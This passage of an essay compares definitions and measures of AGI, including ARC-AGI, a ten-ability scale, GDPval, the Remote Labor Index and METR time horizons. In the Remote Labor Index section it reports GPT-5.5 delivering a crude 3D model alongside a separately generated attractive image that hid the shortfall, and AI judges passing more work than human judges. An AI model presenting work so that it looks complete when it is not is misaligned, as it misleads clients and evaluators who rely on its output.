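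The thousand programs and the system that cannot learn next year's jobs both score badly on this measure. The expensive learner scores as well as a person because the formula does not include price.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces something. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, also accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A judge who learned the law slowly but now decides hard cases wisely seems intelligent in a way the formula doesn't measure.

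### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to approximate this measure. Each task in the 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one thing can be inside another. That keeps the priors of people and machines roughly equal. Giving only a few examples limits experience, and using a new rule for every task makes memorised answers useless.

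The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the tests, gives the tests' history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2020 winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry in the foundation's contest reached 53.5 per cent with a system that trained itself further during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and takes people about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

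Some of the progress on these grid puzzles may have been "bought" in the way Chollet warned about. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successes. The foundation believes something like this happened with leading models, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour code, referring to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the foundation's instructions had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

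ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program at most half the combined length of two separate solutions could solve both games. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

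The AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needs to finish the level and a is the number the AI needs, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

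Because the score squares efficiency, a system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores only 25 per cent. A system that plays the first four levels as efficiently as a person and never finishes the fifth scores 67 per cent. This ranking makes sense if intelligence is efficiency, but an employer would usually prefer the system that finished all five levels.

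The human standard is also higher than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could use a game if at least two completed it, so saying that humans can solve every game does not mean that a typical person can. The comparison on each level also leaves out players who did not finish it. Someone who gave up early in half the games would score not much above 50 per cent, and we would still call that person generally intelligent.

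When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored even 1 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all the games in fewer actions than people typically need. It cost around $340 a game, about 19 times what ARC Prize paid a person who completed one, so on this narrow range of tasks it was a real example of a learner that costs many times the wage. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

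This is good evidence that AI systems can now learn some unfamiliar things from very little experience, but the learning is still limited. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most take a person only a few minutes. The score also doesn't measure how long a model thinks between moves or how much training it had beforehand, so it covers only part of the P and E in Chollet's formula. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

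### Whether most work already requires learning

A system that does 80 per cent of today's work but cannot learn a new job may be impossible. A bookkeeper who joins a firm has to learn which customers pay late, how the manager likes the reports and what the last bookkeeper left unfinished. If the firm changes its software a month later, the bookkeeper has to learn that too. Nearly every job requires this kind of learning, so a system that could not learn would do badly even at today's work. On this view, testing whether a system outperforms people at most work already tests whether it can learn, and does so better than any game could, because learning on the job goes on for years.

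Much of this reply is true. New occupations are also rarely entirely new. The first social media managers already knew how to write and handle publicity. A system that could learn how any firm works could probably do many of the jobs that people invent later.

But the developer can do much of the learning on a system's behalf. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models could automate any field in which they had enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether answers were correct. Companies would pay to collect the knowledge and build the checking tools, starting with the most profitable fields. The foundation expected AI agents to transform most of the economy eventually, but it judged that the models it had tested fell short of AGI because they coped poorly with unfamiliar fields. The later ARC-AGI-3 results weaken that judgment, but a company could still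 automate one occupation after another, retraining its system whenever the work changed. Most of the ability to learn new jobs would then belong to the company's staff.

Performance at work is therefore stronger evidence of intelligence when less preparation went into each job. If engineers spent months preparing a system for each of 500 occupations, the result mainly shows what the engineers can do. It would be very strong evidence of general intelligence if a single system learned its five-hundredth occupation from the same handbook and few weeks of corrections that a new employee gets. The finished work might look the same in both cases, so an assessor would need the developer's records to tell them apart.

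### Scoring ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people by mental ability rather than by work or learning speed. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

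The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total and divided into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 per cent each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand against the descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. A system that passes everything scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI.

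| Ability, out of 10 | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
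| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reactions, fast reading | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists none for any model after GPT-5, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that on-the-spot reasoning, at least, has improved a great deal since then.

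The scale measures what Hendrycks and colleagues call "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Its benchmark is a well-educated adult, who does not know how to audit a bank or fit a boiler, so a system could score 100 per cent without knowing either. The scale can therefore count an ordinary person as generally intelligent, which the economic definition does not.

The total score is less informative than the table. A system with full marks on everything except hearing would get 90 per cent, and so would one that could store no new memories, though the second would be far less capable of holding down a job. Because testers can examine each ability separately, ten specialised programs sharing one chat window might score very well. The measures disagree about the four test cases as follows.

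| Case | Outperforming people at most paid work | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand specialised programs | Passes if a collection counts | Fails | Could score highly |
| Does 80% of work, cannot learn new jobs | Passes | Fails | Loses marks on memory and reasoning |
| Learns anything, costs fifty times the wage | Fails if price counts | Passes | Passes once educated |
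| Ordinary person | Fails | Passes | Close to 100% if well educated |

Chollet's measure gives the most plausible answers for these four cases, but it is the hardest to apply to something as large as a profession. The cases also give a lot of weight to learning, and someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as knowledge and judgment might choose different ones.

### Notes in place of memory

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories may be less serious than it looks. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the work it does one day doesn't change what it knows the next. But it can write notes and read them later, and people also rely on diaries, files and colleagues for much of what they need to remember at work.

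Experiments with ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference this can make. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 kept its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed it when it became too long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up. Faisal reports a similar gap for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 per cent when it could carry its reasoning forward and 70.3 per cent under the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes.

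*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of agents that had no training on the test games. Each agent tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any useful scripts in files it could consult later. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access.

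So notes can replace memory well enough for a model to learn a short game, but it's less clear that they can replace years of experience. A nurse may be able to tell that a patient is getting worse without being able to write down how they know, and a model that relied on the nurse's notes would miss that knowledge. As notes accumulate, they are also useful only if the model can find the right ones when it needs them.

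It also matters who designed the notebook. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for three of the public games, then tried such software on the rest. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Where people have worked out in advance what a system should record, part of the intelligence is theirs. General-purpose storage that a system organises for itself is much closer to a memory, and there is no good reason to mark the system down because that storage is outside the model.

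### Tests designed for people

Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests because humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. Chollet pointed out in 2019 that psychologists validate such tests by showing that they predict things people value, such as success at school. People who do well on one test also tend to do well on others, so we can use a fairly short battery to estimate abilities it doesn't test.

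Neither fact automatically holds for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination we would hardly expect in a healthy adult. Reciting a long list of digits tells us something about a person's concentration, but a computer can do it by reading from a stored file. High marks may therefore mean less for a machine than for a person.

Low marks may also mean less. A blind lawyer would lose points for visual processing and still be generally intelligent, and a machine that lacks some human ability might get the same results in another way. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one so that "compensatory strategies" can't mask a weakness. This helps with diagnosis, but a system that compensates well enough to do a job has still done it, and the argument from work rightly counts its equivalent ability as an ability.

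Testing systems on real work avoids many of these problems, because an employer can judge a contract or a repaired pipe without a theory of the mind that did the work. This is an advantage of the economic definition, but it does not show that the definition measures intelligence.

### Whether "general" is the wrong goal

All of these measures treat human intelligence as general. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, disagree. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we think our intelligence is general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Any decent chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen, for example, so they consider him brilliant only by the standards of humans, who are bad at chess.

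Chollet had already conceded much of this. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way as human bodies, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but would not last long in most of the universe. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet still calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as a contradiction.

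Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and, within real limits, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

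They are right about the fraction, but every possible system has limits, so by their standard nothing could be general. We don't normally use the word so strictly. A general practitioner cannot treat every disease, but the term still usefully distinguishes that doctor from a heart surgeon. Their appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem has a similar weakness. The theorem shows that no method beats any other when we average over every possible problem with equal weight, but as Chollet notes, the problems that matter in our universe are nothing like an equal mixture.

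Their practical argument is better. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system that has to cover many. AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, is a good example. They conclude that different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry. If so, developers who aim for human-like breadth may waste effort and overlook valuable things that no human can do.

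Recent progress partly favors broad systems over specialized ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Specialized systems may still do better at any given task once someone has built them, but broad systems have become very good at difficult tasks for which nobody built a specialized one.

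Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize each existing definition of AGI. They consider Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions inconsistent because both call something general while tying it to humans. They say OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. A fixed task list would solve that problem but would leave out new work.

In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Their definition drops the word "general" but requires more breadth than the one in OpenAI's charter, under which most of the valuable work is enough. They leave open what makes a task useful and mention economic value as one possibility, so anyone applying their definition would again have to decide which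 work counts and how much.

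## How much paid work AI systems can do now

Nobody has tested an AI system on a representative sample of all paid work. The closest tests each cover one kind, such as office tasks, freelance projects or programming. AI does at least as well as experienced professionals about 85 per cent of the time on one set of office tasks, but the figure is 21 per cent on one set of freelance projects. People who know only the first figure will therefore think AI is much closer to meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI than people who know only the second.

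### Office tasks

The higher number comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector that people do mostly on a computer, they chose about five with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

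In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare an AI's work with that of another expert in their occupation, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. They do this for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and each comparison takes more than an hour. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Those are the newest official scores, since OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval.

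Counting ties is generous if the question is whether AI outperforms people. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 per cent consisted of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. The judgments are also partly a matter of taste, as two experts comparing the same pair agree only 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23 per cent of their ratings, these experts preferred GPT-5's work. In 29 per cent they rated it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent in which they rated it catastrophic, meaning an error as serious as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Nobody rated the human experts' work for catastrophic errors, so we don't know whether 3 per cent is unusually high.

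In a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET, the US occupational database. Their results suggest that AI improved steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text.

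### Whole freelance projects

The lower number comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that people had already done. Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who sold the researchers the client's brief and files along with their own finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, based on photographs. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 12 hours and cost $200 or less.

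Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94 per cent of the time. The GDPval judges agree much less often, perhaps because most of the AI's work in the RLI was clearly unacceptable.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 per cent, which correspond to 51 and 50 of the 240 projects.

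Some of the rise is due to agents having more time and better tools. Agents originally had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. They now get up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticises the work, and the first revises it before handing it in. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even with a longer time limit and more software, so better models probably account for much of the later increase.

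The failures have also become harder to spot. At launch, evaluators mostly complained of amateurish quality or missing pieces. When a later project required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built only a crude 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A client would have noticed the problem only after opening the model. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. Scores on this kind of work may therefore be much too high if they rely on AI judges alone.

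### Longer and longer programming tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

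*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He says the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

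Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, and horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent success in May 2026. When METR added the same model to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Long horizons also rest on less evidence, because as of January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

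The people METR times are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often be much quicker, so a horizon of one week does not mean that AI can do a week of an experienced employee's work. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update included a few that do not, and models did much worse on those. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

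### Why the scores are so far apart

Freelance projects take longer, but that may not explain the gap between 85 and 21 per cent. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Within the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with the length of the project and may even have risen slightly. Models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but could finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

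The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Evaluators had to be able to judge each project in a web browser, so the index leans towards video, design, music and 3D models. GDPval leans towards research and writing, which suit language models far better. If GDPval consisted of video editing, its scores would probably be much lower too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between tasks and projects.

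Missing information is another cause. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it could not work out the information it needed. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, goes further by mixing the relevant files with those of unrelated clients. In February the best score on it was 30 per cent, compared with 74 per cent on GDPval, although its tasks take people only about two hours. Brand and Burnham point out that the test's makers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the unrelated files account for only some of the difference.

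A person who lacked information needed for a task would ask someone. Models are learning to do this, but when Scale Labs tested whether they notice missing information and ask the right question, the best model scored about 80 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 65 per cent.

Errors also accumulate over a long piece of work. If a job has 20 steps, the AI gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects anything, the chance of getting all 20 right is

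0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

If an AI system gets each step of a task right 97 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is less than 5 per cent. For 20 steps, the chance is 54 per cent. One reason for giving agents a critic is that if the AI or a colleague catches and fixes two errors out of three, each step becomes 99 per cent reliable and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises to 82 per cent.

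By the same arithmetic, an AI that does each part of a ten-part project acceptably 85 per cent of the time would succeed at the whole project only about 20 per cent of the time. This is close to the current score on the Remote Labor Index, though probably by coincidence, given how different the work is. The arithmetic still shows that a system could do well on most tasks and fail at most projects.

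These calculations assume that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is too simple. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third, where trying again would not help.

### What checking costs

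In the earlier example of a safety report, checking used up most of the time that AI saved, and GDPval supplies real figures for this cost. Suppose an expert gives a task to a model once, reviews the result and does the whole task again by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough and H is the time the expert would need alone.

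In GDPval, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as the expert, but it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time. An expert who tried GPT-5 first, reviewed its work and did the task themselves when it failed would therefore need roughly 360 minutes on average, a saving of only 11 per cent. With GPT-4o, which succeeded much less often, this approach took longer than doing the work unaided.

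If w were 0.85 and nothing else changed, T would drop to about 174 minutes, a saving of 57 per cent. Even a model that never failed would save only 72 per cent, unless the expert checked its work less carefully. The formula slightly understates the time AI saves, because people's work often needs checking too and experts get faster at reviewing with practice. But it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

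### From tasks to occupations

These tests don't cover large parts of most occupations. GDPval omits tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index omits work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and work that takes a long time to judge, such as moving a website up the search rankings.

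The omitted parts of a job are probably harder for AI than the rest. Researchers leave them out because the results are difficult to score, and developers have trouble training models on them for the same reason. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a computer rewards it for correct answers. That method is much less useful for training a model to decide which problem a company should work on next.

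Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with very high scores would change professions without replacing them. Workers would do less by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as many programmers already do. An occupation reorganised like this might need fewer people, but AI could not do it alone.

A few newer tests come closer to real jobs. Agents' Last Exam takes its tasks from the records of professionals in 55 branches of industry, according to thenote.app's *Surprise upset*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 59.3 per cent, but this is probably not the share of tasks it completed, because OpenAI's figure for another model, Claude Fable 5, is much nearer to that model's average score than to its completion rate. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7 per cent, while The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports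 that it completed 22 per cent of the tasks and earned an average score of 40.5 per cent. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but unfinished work, such as half a tax return, is of little use to a client.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Epoch is only one research organisation, so the result may not carry over to an insurance office. But the test included the best recent models and used tasks that a real employer needed done, so it is some of the strongest evidence against reading GDPval's 85 per cent as a share of jobs.

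AI research is a useful case because METR's tasks resemble it and developers have strong reasons to automate it. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

### Use and employment

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much paid work people hand over to generative AI.

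Studies disagree about whether AI has had much effect on employment. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review several in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

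Freelance work may change first because clients can easily move it from people to machines. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, but clients could plausibly ask for more ambitious projects when part of the work becomes cheap.

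Even if these studies agreed, they would measure how widely AI is used, not how much work it can do, and the two could differ widely. Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks and did them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This scenario is at least as demanding as most readings of OpenAI's definition. The economists still expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 per cent today, with only about half of the fall due to AI. If they are right, AI could meet the definition while most people who have jobs now kept working. The decline among young workers doesn't show that AI already meets the definition, because firms can stop hiring beginners without having a machine that can do an experienced worker's job.

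### Whether it amounts to "most"

Workers in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total American wages. Even if a system outperformed people at everything in those occupations, that work would account for less than a third of wages. To conclude that AI can do most paid work, we have to assume that it does about as well at desk work nobody has tested.

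The table below applies that assumption to the imaginary economy used earlier, where desk work makes up 70 per cent of the kinds of task, 40 per cent of the hours and half of the wages. It shows the share of all work AI would do if it succeeded at desk work as often as the best models do on GDPval or on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), and did no other work.

| Measured by | All work, GDPval rate | All work, RLI rate | Without physical work, GDPval rate | Without physical work, RLI rate |
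|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 59% | 15% | 66% | 17% |
| Hours | 34% | 9% | 45% | 11% |
| Wages | 42% | 11% | 53% | 13% |

At the RLI rate, AI is far below half on every measure. At the GDPval rate, it passes half if we count kinds of task, which is the weakest way to count, or if we count wages and leave out physical work. The wage result also depends on counting ties with professionals as successes. Without ties, AI would have to beat professionals at more than 80 per cent of desk work to stay above half, and GPT-5.2 Pro's share of outright wins in February was 60 per cent.

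None of these tests involves physical work, so the table counts AI as doing none of it. That is reasonable for the models tested, which produce files, but another machine might do better. If work is measured in hours and physical work counts, a system could not do most of the paid work in this economy through desk work alone, because desk work takes up only 40 per cent of the hours. It would also have to do some of the nursing, cooking, driving or building.

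## The standard of matching top experts in every field

The tests of paid work mostly compare AI with experienced professionals. If the judges compared it with the world's best accountant or film editor instead, its scores would fall even though its abilities hadn't changed. The most demanding common definition of AGI applies that comparison to every field at once, requiring one system to match the leading human in physics, law, poetry and everything else people do with their minds.

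### From a typical adult to a team of experts

Definitions of AGI compare machines with seven main groups of people. From the lowest standard to the highest, they are typical adults, well-educated adults, median professionals, the top 10 per cent of professionals, the top 1 per cent, the best person in each field, and whole teams of experts.

The gaps in skill between ordinary adults, median professionals and top experts depend on the field. Hardly any English-speaking adults, even well-educated ones, can translate a Japanese contract, so a system could do it better than 99 per cent of them and still be useless to a law firm. A median professional translator does it well enough, and few clients would notice the difference between that translator and the best one. The gap between the median professional and the best is much larger in mathematics, where most professionals never prove a theorem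 that anyone outside their specialism hears about.

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, has a definition near each end of this range. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Most people have done neither, so a system could reach minimal AGI and still be far from full AGI.

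Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. But Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein Test" that almost no human could have passed. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Any later physics in the training data would invalidate the test. The test also sets a high level of ability without checking breadth, since a system might rediscover general relativity and still be very bad at running a school.

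Hassabis and Legg now direct the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with James Manyika of Google. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with the full set of the human brain's mental abilities. That could mean every kind of ability an ordinary brain has, at the level of a typical adult, or everything that any brain has ever achieved, including Einstein's work.

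The essay *Keep the Future Human* avoids this ambiguity by giving each level its own name. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks at the level of an average person. "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help or supervision. To picture full AGI, the essay suggests imagining one system that can do what all ten of the most knowledgeable and competent people you know of can do, including scientists, chief executives and writers.

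The most exact definition near the top comes from a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. In its April and May 2026 survey, a commercially available system counted as AGI if it met two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
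2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The price limit makes some difference. GPT-6 Astra's cost on the ARC-AGI-3 games was about 19 times what a human player received, which would be far above the limit.

In a footnote to its summary, the institute words the question differently, asking for the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best human at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording raises the required skill from the top tenth to the best human, but reduces the required breadth from every occupation to most tasks. Anyone who quotes a LEAP forecast for AGI should therefore say which wording they mean.

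The highest standard compares AI with teams of experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.

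| Comparison group | Definition | What must reach that level |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people do |
| Typical adult | AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks |
| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities |
| Median professional | Level 2 in Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks |
| Top 10 per cent | Level 3 in Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks |
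| Top 10 per cent | LEAP's two conditions | 90 per cent of tasks in every non-physical occupation |
| Top 1 per cent | Level 4 in Morris and colleagues, where they place OpenAI's charter | Most cognitive tasks |
| Best person in each field | Legg's full AGI | The whole range of human cognition |
| Teams of experts | ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks |

Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with level 2, but the two can differ widely because Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the relevant skill.

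The last column matters as much as the first. Morris and colleagues require "most" tasks. They expect the right proportion to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, since people's abilities are also uneven and we still call people generally intelligent. Requiring every task would make any of these definitions much harder to meet, even at the same level of skill.

### Why the weakest field decides

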